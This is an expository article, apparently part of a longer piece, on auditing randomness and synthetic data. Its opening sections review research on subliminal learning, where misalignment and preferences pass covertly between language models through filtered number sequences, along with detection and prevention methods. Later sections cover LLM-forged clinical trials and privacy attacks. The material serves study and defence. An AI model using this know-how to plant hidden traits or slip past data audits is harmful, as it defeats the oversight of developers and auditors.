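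Misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or hostile answers, also passed from teacher to student through number sequences. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on a misaligned teacher's remaining numbers still gave harmful answers. The same happened when they trained students on the teacher's written reasoning on problems, after filtering it to keep only correct, harmless-looking text.

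Some traits don't transfer. Cloud and colleagues mention in replies to readers that they failed to pass on wealth-seeking behaviour. They also say that a student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher may develop a preference for other birds too. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the main result but found that the effect varied widely. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. The effect reversed for elephants, dogs and tigers, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

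Number sequences often pass on the topic of a teacher model's preference more than the attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

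The effect depends heavily on the two models being related. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1, its mini version and its nano version did not influence one another, although they split text into the same tokens. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. This pattern suggests that the numbers don't carry a general association with owls, because unrelated models should have picked that up too.

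### Why copying numbers can move other answers

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this. A simplified version needs only two scores inside a model: o, the score of "owl" as a favourite animal, and n, the score of some number in a sequence. Both depend on the model's weights w₁, w₂, and so on. Their overlap is

c = Σ (∂o/∂wᵢ)(∂n/∂wᵢ),

which is positive if changing the weights to raise o also raises n, and negative if it lowers n.

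The teacher takes one small training step of size ε that raises o. This changes its n by εc. The student starts from the same weights and takes a step of size η to bring its own n closer to the teacher's. Because the student has the same overlap c, its owl score changes by

η × εc × c = ηεc².

The change in the owl score, ηεc², can't be negative because c is squared. The teacher's number score goes up if c is positive and down if c is negative, and copying either change raises the owl score. Each number may contribute very little, but the contributions add up over many numbers. In a student with different starting weights, the overlap is some other value c′ and the change is ηεcc′, which is positive for some numbers and negative for others, so the contributions tend to cancel.

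The full theorem holds for any training inputs and any objective used to train the teacher. After one sufficiently small training step to imitate the teacher, the student does no worse on that objective than before.

The theorem covers a much narrower setting than the experiment. In their replies, Cloud and colleagues note that it assumes a single training step, a student that copies the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled text, and unfiltered outputs. The owl teacher also got its preference from a prompt, not from a training step, although fine-tuned teachers pass on traits too. The theorem also allows an effect of zero. One co-author concedes that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict the results.

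*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise treats the theorem as a local statement, which doesn't cover later steps once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect over full training runs in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their student learned to recognise digits even though it copied only some extra outputs that had no assigned meaning, on inputs that were not handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora tracked training in that set-up in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The imitation step and the digit-learning step pointed weakly in the same direction throughout, and this contributed to what the student learned.

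Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific mechanism for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt "You love cats" acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The vector changes how the model talks about animals and also which numbers it chooses, in ways specific to that model. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar vector, which also makes it talk about cats. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the trait. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated preferences, and those four traits did not transfer.

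Shared weights greatly help a trait pass between models, but they are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of a small model, Pythia-160M, that differ in random starting weights, training data order, or both. They counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

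| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the weakest of these results is well above chance, but the typical rise for an unrelated pair is less than one percentage point.

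### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most experiments on open-weight models do not retrain all the weights. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each original table of weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + s × BA

Here s is a scaling factor, B has r columns and A has r rows. The *rank* r limits how complicated the correction can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction adjusts 64,000.

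In mid-2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from the use of LoRA. When they varied the LoRA rank, cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle, owl and wolf preferences at rank 64, with weaker effects at lower and higher ranks. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with it in any of three models.

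Nief and colleagues found that changing the system prompt can also weaken the effect. One Qwen student, trained on wolf numbers with Qwen's standard system prompt, named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. These results don't settle why the GPT-4.1 experiments succeeded, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

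In reply, Tang and colleagues reported transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, an optimiser that Blank and colleagues had thought too crude to work. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) then replied with *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, which explained the inverted U. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, or step size, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the inverted U disappeared and transfer fell as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

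With 500,000 different sequences, however, students at every rank tested acquired the preference strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned students. Repeating a small set did not have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, high-rank students were still below the level reached after two passes over 25,800 sequences. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student can memorise a small data set, while a large data set is easier to fit by learning the teacher's distribution, which includes the trait.

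They picked the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, which slightly inflates every result but can't explain differences this large. So LoRA is not the cause, though it greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The finding about prompts still holds, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the system prompt used in training.

### What tests on the numbers can show

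A randomness test is almost useless for detecting a hidden trait, because language models write non-random numbers with or without one. Van der Weijden and colleagues plotted the numbers from a teacher model that loved pandas and from a control. Both sets had the same peaks, mostly at numbers with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678, so a chi-square test against a uniform distribution would reject uniformity for both.

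A two-sample test is better because it checks whether these numbers differ from those of an otherwise identical teacher without the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues ran something close to this. They trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to tell trait sequences from control sequences. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the two sets are not meaningfully separable.

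A single sequence gives only weak evidence, but a two-sample test can pool the evidence from thousands. With 2,000 fresh sequences of each type, the score would fall between about 48.2% and 51.8% in 95% of trials by chance alone, so 53% would be a significant difference. It is therefore reasonable to argue that a formal two-sample test would detect the trait, but this experiment did not establish that.

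A test that compares only how often each number appears could miss most of the signal in some models. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that copied only how often each number came first in the biased teacher's replies, drawing every number independently. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Number counts therefore carry much of the signal in Pythia's output, while most of the signal in OLMo's must lie in the joint distribution, meaning how the numbers depend on the prompt and on one another.

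A rejection would also not show what the difference means. A prompt asking the teacher to be brief might shift its numbers as much as a preference for owls does. To run the test, the auditor needs a version of the teacher without the trait, and someone who has bought a data set will rarely have one.

Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the trait in the numbers by inspecting many examples by hand, asking language models to classify the data, and putting examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would notice the trait. None of these methods worked reliably. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents looked for several forms of harmful fine-tuning, and subliminal learning was the hardest to detect.

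### Using the model itself as the detector

The same numbers look quite different to the model that wrote them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the average loss, or surprise, of a model that reads the data under a system prompt s. If the teacher wrote the data under the prompt s*, the expected loss is

L(s) = entropy of the teacher's output + D(P under s* ‖ P under s),

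where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the growth rate of a bettor's capital. The first term does not depend on s, and the divergence is zero only when both prompts give the same distribution. In principle, then, the prompt that best predicts the numbers is the one that produced them.

The gap is large. Across four animals, Qwen2.5-7B's average loss was 0.410 under the true prompt and 0.516 under its default prompt. If those are averages per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, a bettor who knew the true prompt and bet against the default would multiply their capital by 20 after about

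ln 20 / 0.106 = 28 tokens,

which is less than one reply of ten three-digit numbers, since Qwen reads each digit as a token. A simple classifier barely beat guessing on sequences from the same model. The comparison is loose, because the two studies generated their own data, but it suggests that the evidence is plentiful for anyone who has the right model and the right prompt.

An auditor doesn't know the system prompt and has to search for it. SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model repeat its system prompt in words, and builds up an answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that lower the loss most. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier, similar method succeeded in seven runs, and the other seven methods they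 tried succeeded in none, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed prompts.

SALVE also identified the animal from the numbers of two Llama models that showed almost no transfer under the usual training. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors, the Llama students did acquire the preference. An auditor who approves a data set because one student trained on it showed nothing unusual may therefore be wrong about the next student. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the same 25,800 sequences gave results of 3% or 87%, depending on the training method.

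Most tests of SALVE used teacher models whose trait came from a prompt. SALVE was much less reliable when the trait came from a steering vector.

Other methods examine the student after training. Amjith and colleagues translate the change in a student's weights into the words it favours, which identified the trait of nearly every student. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train one copy of a model on each of several data sets from the same teacher, such as numbers, colour names and news summaries. The copies learn different skills from these tasks, but the trait should push all their weights in the same direction. Their method, STIFLE, looks for the part of the weight changes that varies least between copies relative to its size. Exaggerating that part made the model mention the teacher's preferred animal in answers to unrelated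 questions, which revealed the trait without anyone having to guess it. STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone still has to check what that direction does. The tests covered only animal preferences in one model.

### Preventing the transfer

Filtering may not help, because the number sequences may contain nothing a filter can recognise. The simplest precaution for numbers is to use a student from a different model family, since transfer between unrelated models is usually weak. This is less dependable for ordinary text. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), traits in more realistic data can cross between model families and survive both filtering and paraphrasing. Feng and colleagues cite others' suggestion that this happens because such text keeps faint traces of meaning that any model can pick up.

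*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* also lists two measures that reduce transfer in some settings: rewording the prompts and mixing data from several teachers. A third measure, *inoculation prompting*, explicitly requests the unwanted trait in the prompt during training, so that the student is less likely to build the trait into its weights. Its effectiveness can depend on how precisely the prompt names the trait.

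Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, instead limit how far the student drifts in the direction of a known trait during training. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task. Egan and colleagues object that defences of this type require the developer to know which trait to look for. In their own experiments, subtracting the direction that STIFLE found removed the animal preference and barely changed task performance.

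General restraints on training, such as a penalty on large weight changes, can make a student more likely to pick up unintended traits. Feng and colleagues found that high-rank students trained on 10,000 sequences barely acquired the cat preference without this penalty but acquired it strongly with it.

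## Synthetic patients and survey respondents

Researchers use language models to produce records that should resemble a real population, such as patients in a clinical trial or poll respondents. The target is a joint distribution over many variables. A data set can match the real population on each variable separately and still contain combinations that real people rarely or never show.

### A fabricated eye-surgery trial

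In November 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to fabricate a clinical trial. According to a MedPage Today article on the blog Awesome Capital (2023), they asked for data on 300 eyes of 250 patients with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, and gave GPT-4 many rules to follow. In the fabricated data, one type of corneal transplant worked better than another. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both types up to two years after surgery.

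*Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. According to *Pesquisa FAPESP*, they found names that did not fit patients' recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between eye tests before and after surgery.

The check on ages tests for randomness. When ages cover several decades, their final digits should be close to uniform, so the auditor needs no reference sample. The excess of 7s could reflect many language models' preference for the number 7, but GPT-4 could run Python code to build the table, so that code may be the cause.

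The check on correlation needs a reference, and experts disagree about what it should be. In a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, Wjst wrote that he did not expect a high correlation between vision before and after surgery. This is plausible, since a transplant replaces much of the faulty cornea. Wjst still considered the data an obvious fake because they had no missing values, some operations were dated to weekends, and a suspicious number of patients were 17 years old.

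### How much a missing correlation reveals

Suppose that two eye measurements have a correlation of 0.5 in real patients, and that a forger draws each from its correct distribution but independently of the other. A standard formula, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n patients. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.549, and 0 stays 0. With 250 patients the standard error is 0.064, so the forged data typically lie about

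0.549 / 0.064 = 8.6

standard errors from the target. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on either measurement alone will pass as often as it does for real patients.

If the auditor has to estimate the true correlation from another 250 patients, the standard error rises to 0.090 and the gap falls to 6.1 standard errors, which is still overwhelming evidence. But if the true correlation is only 0.1, the gap is 1.6 standard errors even when the auditor knows that exactly. So if Wjst is right about vision after a transplant, the missing correlation is weak evidence of fraud.

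### Better forgeries

Taloni told Hanson, in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, that a forger could correct such flaws with further prompts. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), now with Wjst, tested this in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. They had GPT-4o fabricate 12 data sets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 checks, of which 103 found signs of fabrication. The most common signs (12 cases each) were names that did not match the patient's sex, first visits at weekends and correlations below 0.1.

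They then built a custom version of GPT-4o with detailed instructions to avoid these flaws. On 12 new data sets, only 14 of 304 checks found a problem, and four of the data sets passed as authentic. If every check were a significance test at the 5% level, genuine data would fail about 15, so the refined data sets can no longer be identified by the number of failures. They may still be distinguishable by which checks they fail, because some, such as the one on names, should hardly ever fail on genuine data.

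Wilkinson was less worried. Soon after the 2023 paper, he told Hanson that every GPT data set he had examined was poor, and that most forgers don't know enough to ask for a better one. People also forged trial data without AI. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites an audit that found false data in 44% of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020.

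### Patients made from averages

Synthetic patients also have honest uses. Hospitals often cannot share records, and a realistic substitute lets researchers write and test their analysis code before they get access. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a substitute from summary statistics. They gave three models the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of nine numerical variables from 1,000 Japanese hospital records of hip-fracture patients, along with the proportions for sex, fracture type and surgery, but no correlations. They then asked each model for 1,000 plausible patients.

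Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the nine means to within 0.027 standard deviations on average. The correlations were much less accurate:

| Pair of variables | Real | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation, length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Independence at admission, at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Days until rehabilitation, until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

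Real patients who stay longer receive more rehabilitation. This link is almost absent in Claude's data, where 24 synthetic patients received more rehabilitation than even a generous daily limit would allow over their stay. No real patient in the sample exceeded that limit.

These errors carry over into any analysis of the data. Momosaki and colleagues fitted a regression to Claude's synthetic patients to predict how independent patients are at discharge. It explained 63% of the variance among the synthetic patients, but on real patients it did slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone. A regression fitted to real patients explained 26% of the variance. Each language model produced only one data set, so the results can't be used to rank them.

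### People who are too alike

Models can also miss the target distribution for a single variable, even when the prompt states it. Zhao and colleagues, who had found that models are poor at drawing random numbers, asked six models to write 1,000 image prompts each, in separate calls. Each image prompt had to describe a person in a coat, and the instructions gave target distributions for sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour.

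Heights were meant to follow a bell curve with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the models' standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. Llama-3.3 had the smallest, with a mean of 172.5 cm, so practically none of its people would be taller than 180 cm, compared with 14% in the target. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%, and made 33.5% of its people Asian instead of 6.5%. Llama-4 made 97% of its people women. Even when asked for one attribute at a time, the models passed only one of 20 tests.

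The target distribution is also flawed, because the instructions were to draw each attribute independently of the others. A model that followed them perfectly would pass every one of these tests, but women in its population would be as tall as men on average.

A model can match the average survey answer and still miss the spread. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Korean shoppers responded to 12 promotions for instant noodles. Four models predicted a purchase every time, but their purchase rates were only about five percentage points too high because nearly all the real shoppers bought something.

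Moon and colleagues compared models' predictions of how many packs people would buy with a simple baseline, the distribution of all human answers regardless of promotion. The baseline was closer to the real answers, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.64 packs, compared with 1.47 for the best model. Models did much better on the choice between three brands, where several clearly beat the baseline.

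### Opinions that fit together too well

Unlike the forged trials, which lacked correlations, simulated survey respondents usually give answers that correlate too strongly. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. The average correlation between questions was 0.36 for the median model, compared with 0.22 for the 263 real employees surveyed.

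Their scoring system shows that a match on separate questions can mean little. They drew each answer independently from the human frequencies for that question. The resulting respondents had no consistent views, and they scored 0.99 out of 1 for their distributions and 0 for their correlations.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the answer scale instead of text. An analyst can then get a single answer by rounding the expected value or by drawing at random from the probabilities. For all 14 models, drawing at random made the distributions more realistic but the correlations less realistic, because it adds separate noise to each answer.

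The best language model scored 0.813 overall. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also used answers from 163 other employees to fit a *Gaussian copula*, a standard statistical model that reproduces each question's distribution and the correlations between pairs of questions. It scored 0.824. The difference is within the margin of error, so a researcher who already has some real answers may gain nothing from a language model. Newer models were no better, and in five of ten product lines the latest release scored clearly below an earlier one.

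Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, also found excess correlation between political opinions. They gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of respondents to three US surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. In one survey, the correlations were still 1.5 to 2.4 times as strong as real people's after the answers were adjusted to match the human frequencies on each question.

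Raising the temperature lowers these correlations, but for the wrong reason. If a share R of the variance in each answer reflects a stable view and the rest is random noise, then

observed correlation = R × correlation between the stable views.

Suppose the stable views of simulated people correlate at 0.4, while the answers of real people correlate at 0.2. Adding noise until R = 0.5 lowers the simulated correlation to 0.2, which matches the real one only because two errors cancel.

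An auditor can detect this by asking each simulated person the same question twice. When real respondents answered again after ten days, 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale. With the usual remedies, such as a higher temperature, invented life stories or an instruction to be diverse, 15% to 18% of the model Qwen's answers switched sides.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting traits, including a level of interest in politics and particular disagreements with their own party. Among methods compared at the same level of consistency, this one had the smallest correlation errors in all six combinations of model and survey. The errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people.

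Another approach is to give the model a real person's answers to other questions. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, agents given these answers varied more than agents given only demographics. They also reproduced an effect that depends on three variables at once, which the demographic agents missed. The method works only for people who have already answered a survey, and it puts their personal answers into the prompt.

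### Training a classifier to find the difference

With 68 questions there are 2,278 pairs to check, and some differences involve three or more variables. A *classifier two-sample test* leaves the search to a program. The auditor mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic records, trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two kinds apart, and counts its correct answers on the other half. If both kinds come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess. Its accuracy on n test records should then be 50%, with a standard error of

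0.5 / √n.

With 250 test records, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and 139 correct answers (55.6%) are enough to reject chance accuracy at the 5% level. The classifier must not have been trained on the test records, because a flexible classifier can memorise which of its training records are real.

The classifier test can find differences that nobody thought to look for, but it has less statistical power than a direct test for a specific difference. Suppose 250 real patients have two measurements that follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and 250 forged patients have the same measurements without the correlation. Even the best possible classifier would be right about only 59% of the records, which is three standard errors above chance. Comparing the two correlations directly gives a difference of six standard errors. The classifier test is weaker because it uses half the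 data for training and scores each remaining record only as right or wrong.

A poorly chosen classifier can miss the difference entirely. Ordinary logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so its accuracy on these patients would stay near 50% however many there were, unless the auditor also gave it the product of the two measurements.

High accuracy may also reflect only a trivial difference between the real and synthetic data. A classifier could have recognised the 2023 trial just from its lack of missing values, even if the eye measurements had been realistic. An auditor should therefore check which variables the classifier relies on, remove trivial differences and run the test again.

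### When the fit is too close

If a program draws 1,000 patients independently from a distribution with the correct means, the sample means will still differ from the correct ones by an average of 0.025 standard deviations. Claude's average error in the hip-fracture study, 0.027, is close to that. Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 0.001, about 25 times smaller than independent draws would give, so something probably adjusted the values to match the targets. Momosaki and colleagues could not tell whether the service had run a hidden calculation.

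The scores in the Lithuanian survey call for similar caution. A second Gaussian copula scored 0.927, while the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.886. The copula scored higher because Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had fitted it to the answers of the same 263 employees that served as the standard.

Gemini received no individual records, so it had none to copy. A generator trained on such records may reproduce them, and in the extreme case it outputs its training data unchanged. That output will have the right distributions and correlations, and a classifier will do no better than chance at telling it from fresh real patients, but anyone who reads it can see the details of real people.

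### Why distance checks miss leaks

The most common safeguard, according to *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024), is the *distance to closest record*. The auditor measures how far each synthetic record is from the most similar record in the training data. *Contrastive Learning-Based privacy metrics in Tabular Synthetic Datasets* (2025) describes the usual comparison, with the same distances for real records held out of training. If the synthetic records lie closer to the training data than the held-out records do, the generator may be copying.

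A comparison of whole distributions can easily miss a few copies. Suppose ten of 1,000 synthetic records are exact copies of real patients' records and the other 990 are harmless. The copies raise the share of records at distance zero from 0 to 1%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 1,000 distances from each group needs a gap of about 6 percentage points to reject at the 5% level, so the synthetic data will usually pass.

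Distance is also an unreliable sign of what an attacker can learn. A generator could disguise each patient by adding ten years to their age and changing other values by fixed amounts. No record would match, but anyone who knew the rule could recover the originals. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that exact matches do not prove memorisation either, because different people can share the same values. According to *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis*, a close match does not worsen privacy if it could have occurred without that person's record.

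Similarity-based privacy metrics can themselves leak training data. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) presents an attack that achieved perfect results after a handful of requests to the software that computes the metrics. For example, if the software counts exact matches between the synthetic data and the training data, an attacker can add a guessed record to the synthetic data and request the count again. If the count rises by one, the guessed record is in the training data. Some companies use these metrics as their only privacy protection.

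A more direct test is a *membership inference attack*, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the training data has a certain disease, knowing that a person's record is included reveals their diagnosis. The auditor trains the generator on some records, withholds others and measures how well an attacker can tell the two groups apart. *Data Plagiarism Index* (2024) uses this approach because similarity metrics provide no guarantee of protection against any attack.

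Some versions of the attack require many extra copies of the generator. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes this as impractical for a company that releases new data every week, and instead uses distances to estimate the probability that a person was in the training data. In every version, the failure of one attack does not show that other attacks would fail.

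*Differential privacy* gives a guarantee against all attacks, including those nobody has thought of. It requires that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any possible output by at most a factor of e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds that someone is in the data can then become at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

certain of it. This is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1, but 99.3% for ε = 5, so a large ε protects very little. Like the entropy of a password, differential privacy is a property of the process that produced the output, and no test of a single data set can establish it. It also reduces fidelity, because the generator has to add enough noise to hide each person's contribution, and small groups usually lose the most accuracy.

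## How auditors choose a test

A test that suits one batch of outputs can mislead on another. A chi-square test against equal frequencies would reject an API that faithfully serves a model that nearly always answers 7, and it would pass a predictable patrol that visits four servers in strict rotation. An auditor needs to know who would gain from predicting the outputs, where the target distribution comes from, whether the outputs matter individually or as a sequence, what evidence is available, and whether the provider might react to the audit.

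### What decides the choice

If someone gains by predicting the outputs, the auditor should measure that gain. For a password thief, the measure is the success rate of the first few guesses, and for an intruder, it is the success rate against the least guarded server. If nobody gains from prediction, some predictability may be part of the intended distribution. For example, real people's answers to one survey question help predict their answers to the next, so simulated respondents with unpredictable answers would be less faithful.

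If the target distribution is given as a formula, the auditor can calculate expected counts directly. If the auditor has only a reference sample, they need a two-sample test, which has to allow for random error in both samples. Experts sometimes disagree about the target, as they did over the correlation between vision before and after eye surgery. The auditor then has to choose one before testing, because the result applies only to that target.

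An auditor can test outputs individually when each comes from a separate call and nobody acts on earlier outputs. If the outputs share a context, or an opponent can see earlier ones, the auditor has to test the whole sequence. Testing individual outputs can also be insufficient when they are watermarked, because each answer can follow the intended distribution while the set of answers to one prompt does not.

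Auditors with better access to a model can calculate what they would otherwise have to infer from its outputs. Ansari, for example, computed models' favourite numbers directly from their token probabilities. With the source code and seeds, auditors can also find that a generator is predictable even though it passes every statistical test.

A provider's reaction matters most in API audits. Zhu and colleagues allow for a provider that uses the prompt and the customer's history to choose between the real model and a substitute. Many services store recent prompts to save computation, so they could recognise an auditor who keeps repeating one. Varied, ordinary-looking prompts are safer, though the auditor will need many more of them if the provider uses the substitute for only some answers.

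| Case | Who gains by predicting | Target | Unit | What the auditor sees | Might the provider react? | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers on request | Depends on the use | Formula | One number, or a batch | Outputs, sometimes probabilities | Unlikely | Chi-square or Kolmogorov–Smirnov; for batches, also serial and autocorrelation tests |
| Passwords | A thief | Uniform | One password | Outputs, sometimes an agent's commands | Unlikely | Repeats, min-entropy, source check |
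| Patrols, answer keys, games | An intruder, student or opponent | Formula | A sequence, if the opponent sees past choices | Outputs | Unlikely | Opponent's gain, given the history |
| Advertised API model | Nobody | Sample from a reference copy | One answer per prompt | Outputs, sometimes probabilities | Yes | Rank-based or kernel test |
| Watermarked text | Nobody, but the key holder can recognise it | The unmarked model | Many answers to one prompt | Outputs | Yes, by hiding the mark | Count of distinct answers, tests for each type of mark |
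| Numbers from a model with a hidden trait | Nobody, but a related model can absorb the trait | Sample from a model without the trait | The whole data set | Outputs, sometimes the model | Possibly | Two-sample test, loss under candidate prompts |
| Synthetic patients and respondents | Nobody, but copies expose real people | Sample of real records | Records with many variables | Records, sometimes the generator | Yes, if it is a forger | Correlations, classifier test, membership attack |

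### Gambling rules demand both properties

Gambling regulators have long required outcomes to be both unpredictable and drawn with the right probabilities. Otherwise, a player in an online casino could beat the house by predicting the next card, or the house could cheat players by shifting the odds.

The British Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021) requires results to be "acceptably random" (requirement 7A), and the operator must be able to demonstrate this with generally accepted methods such as statistical analysis. In its guidance, the Commission asks for generator output that is uniform over the whole range and game outcomes that match their theoretical probabilities. Predicting the next number without complete knowledge of the algorithm and seed should be computationally infeasible, and two copies of a generator should never produce the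 same stream.

The Commission also bans *compensated games*, which adjust the chance of winning according to past payouts. Such a game can return exactly the advertised share of stakes in the long run, so a check on overall frequencies would miss the adjustment. But a player who watches the machine can wait to play until a win is more likely.

The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) calls for an approved test house to analyse the generator's output statistically before release. It lists source code analysis for the rules on how games turn random numbers into results, but not for requirement 7A itself. This leaves a gap in the written strategy, because no statistical test can establish unpredictability, though a test house may well read the generator's code too.

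Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a testing company whose standards regulators can adopt, has stricter requirements for code. Version 3.0 of its online gaming standard (GLI, 2020) requires the laboratory to review every algorithm that affects a random outcome for bias, mistakes, malicious code and undisclosed switches. The laboratory also tests whether the final outcomes follow the intended distribution, which need not be uniform, and whether they are independent between draws and within each draw. The tests must collectively meet a 99% confidence level, which limits the chance of a false alarm across the whole set. The random number generator must also withstand an intelligent attacker who may know its source code.

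A deck of cards shows what code review adds. The Gambling Commission gives the example of a generator that returns numbers from 1 to 100,000, which a game has to convert into one of 52 cards. Suppose the programmer divides each number by 52 and uses the remainder. Since

100,000 = 52 × 1,923 + 4,

four of the cards have 1,924 chances each and the other 48 have 1,923. A chi-square test would need more than a billion draws to detect this reliably, but a reviewer can spot it in one line of code. The program can remove the bias by discarding the top four numbers and drawing again, which GLI allows.

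Code review only helps if the operator runs the code that the laboratory reviewed. GLI therefore requires the system to check its critical program files every 24 hours with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

Rules in North America make similar demands. *Random Number Generator (RNG)*, from Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, requires random numbers to be independent, equally likely and unpredictable, and to pass recognised tests. A US federal rule reproduced by FindLaw also covers the joint distribution, requiring numbers to be random both individually and in the combinations a game uses. If a bingo prize depends on the first five of 75 balls, all 17,259,390 combinations must be equally likely.

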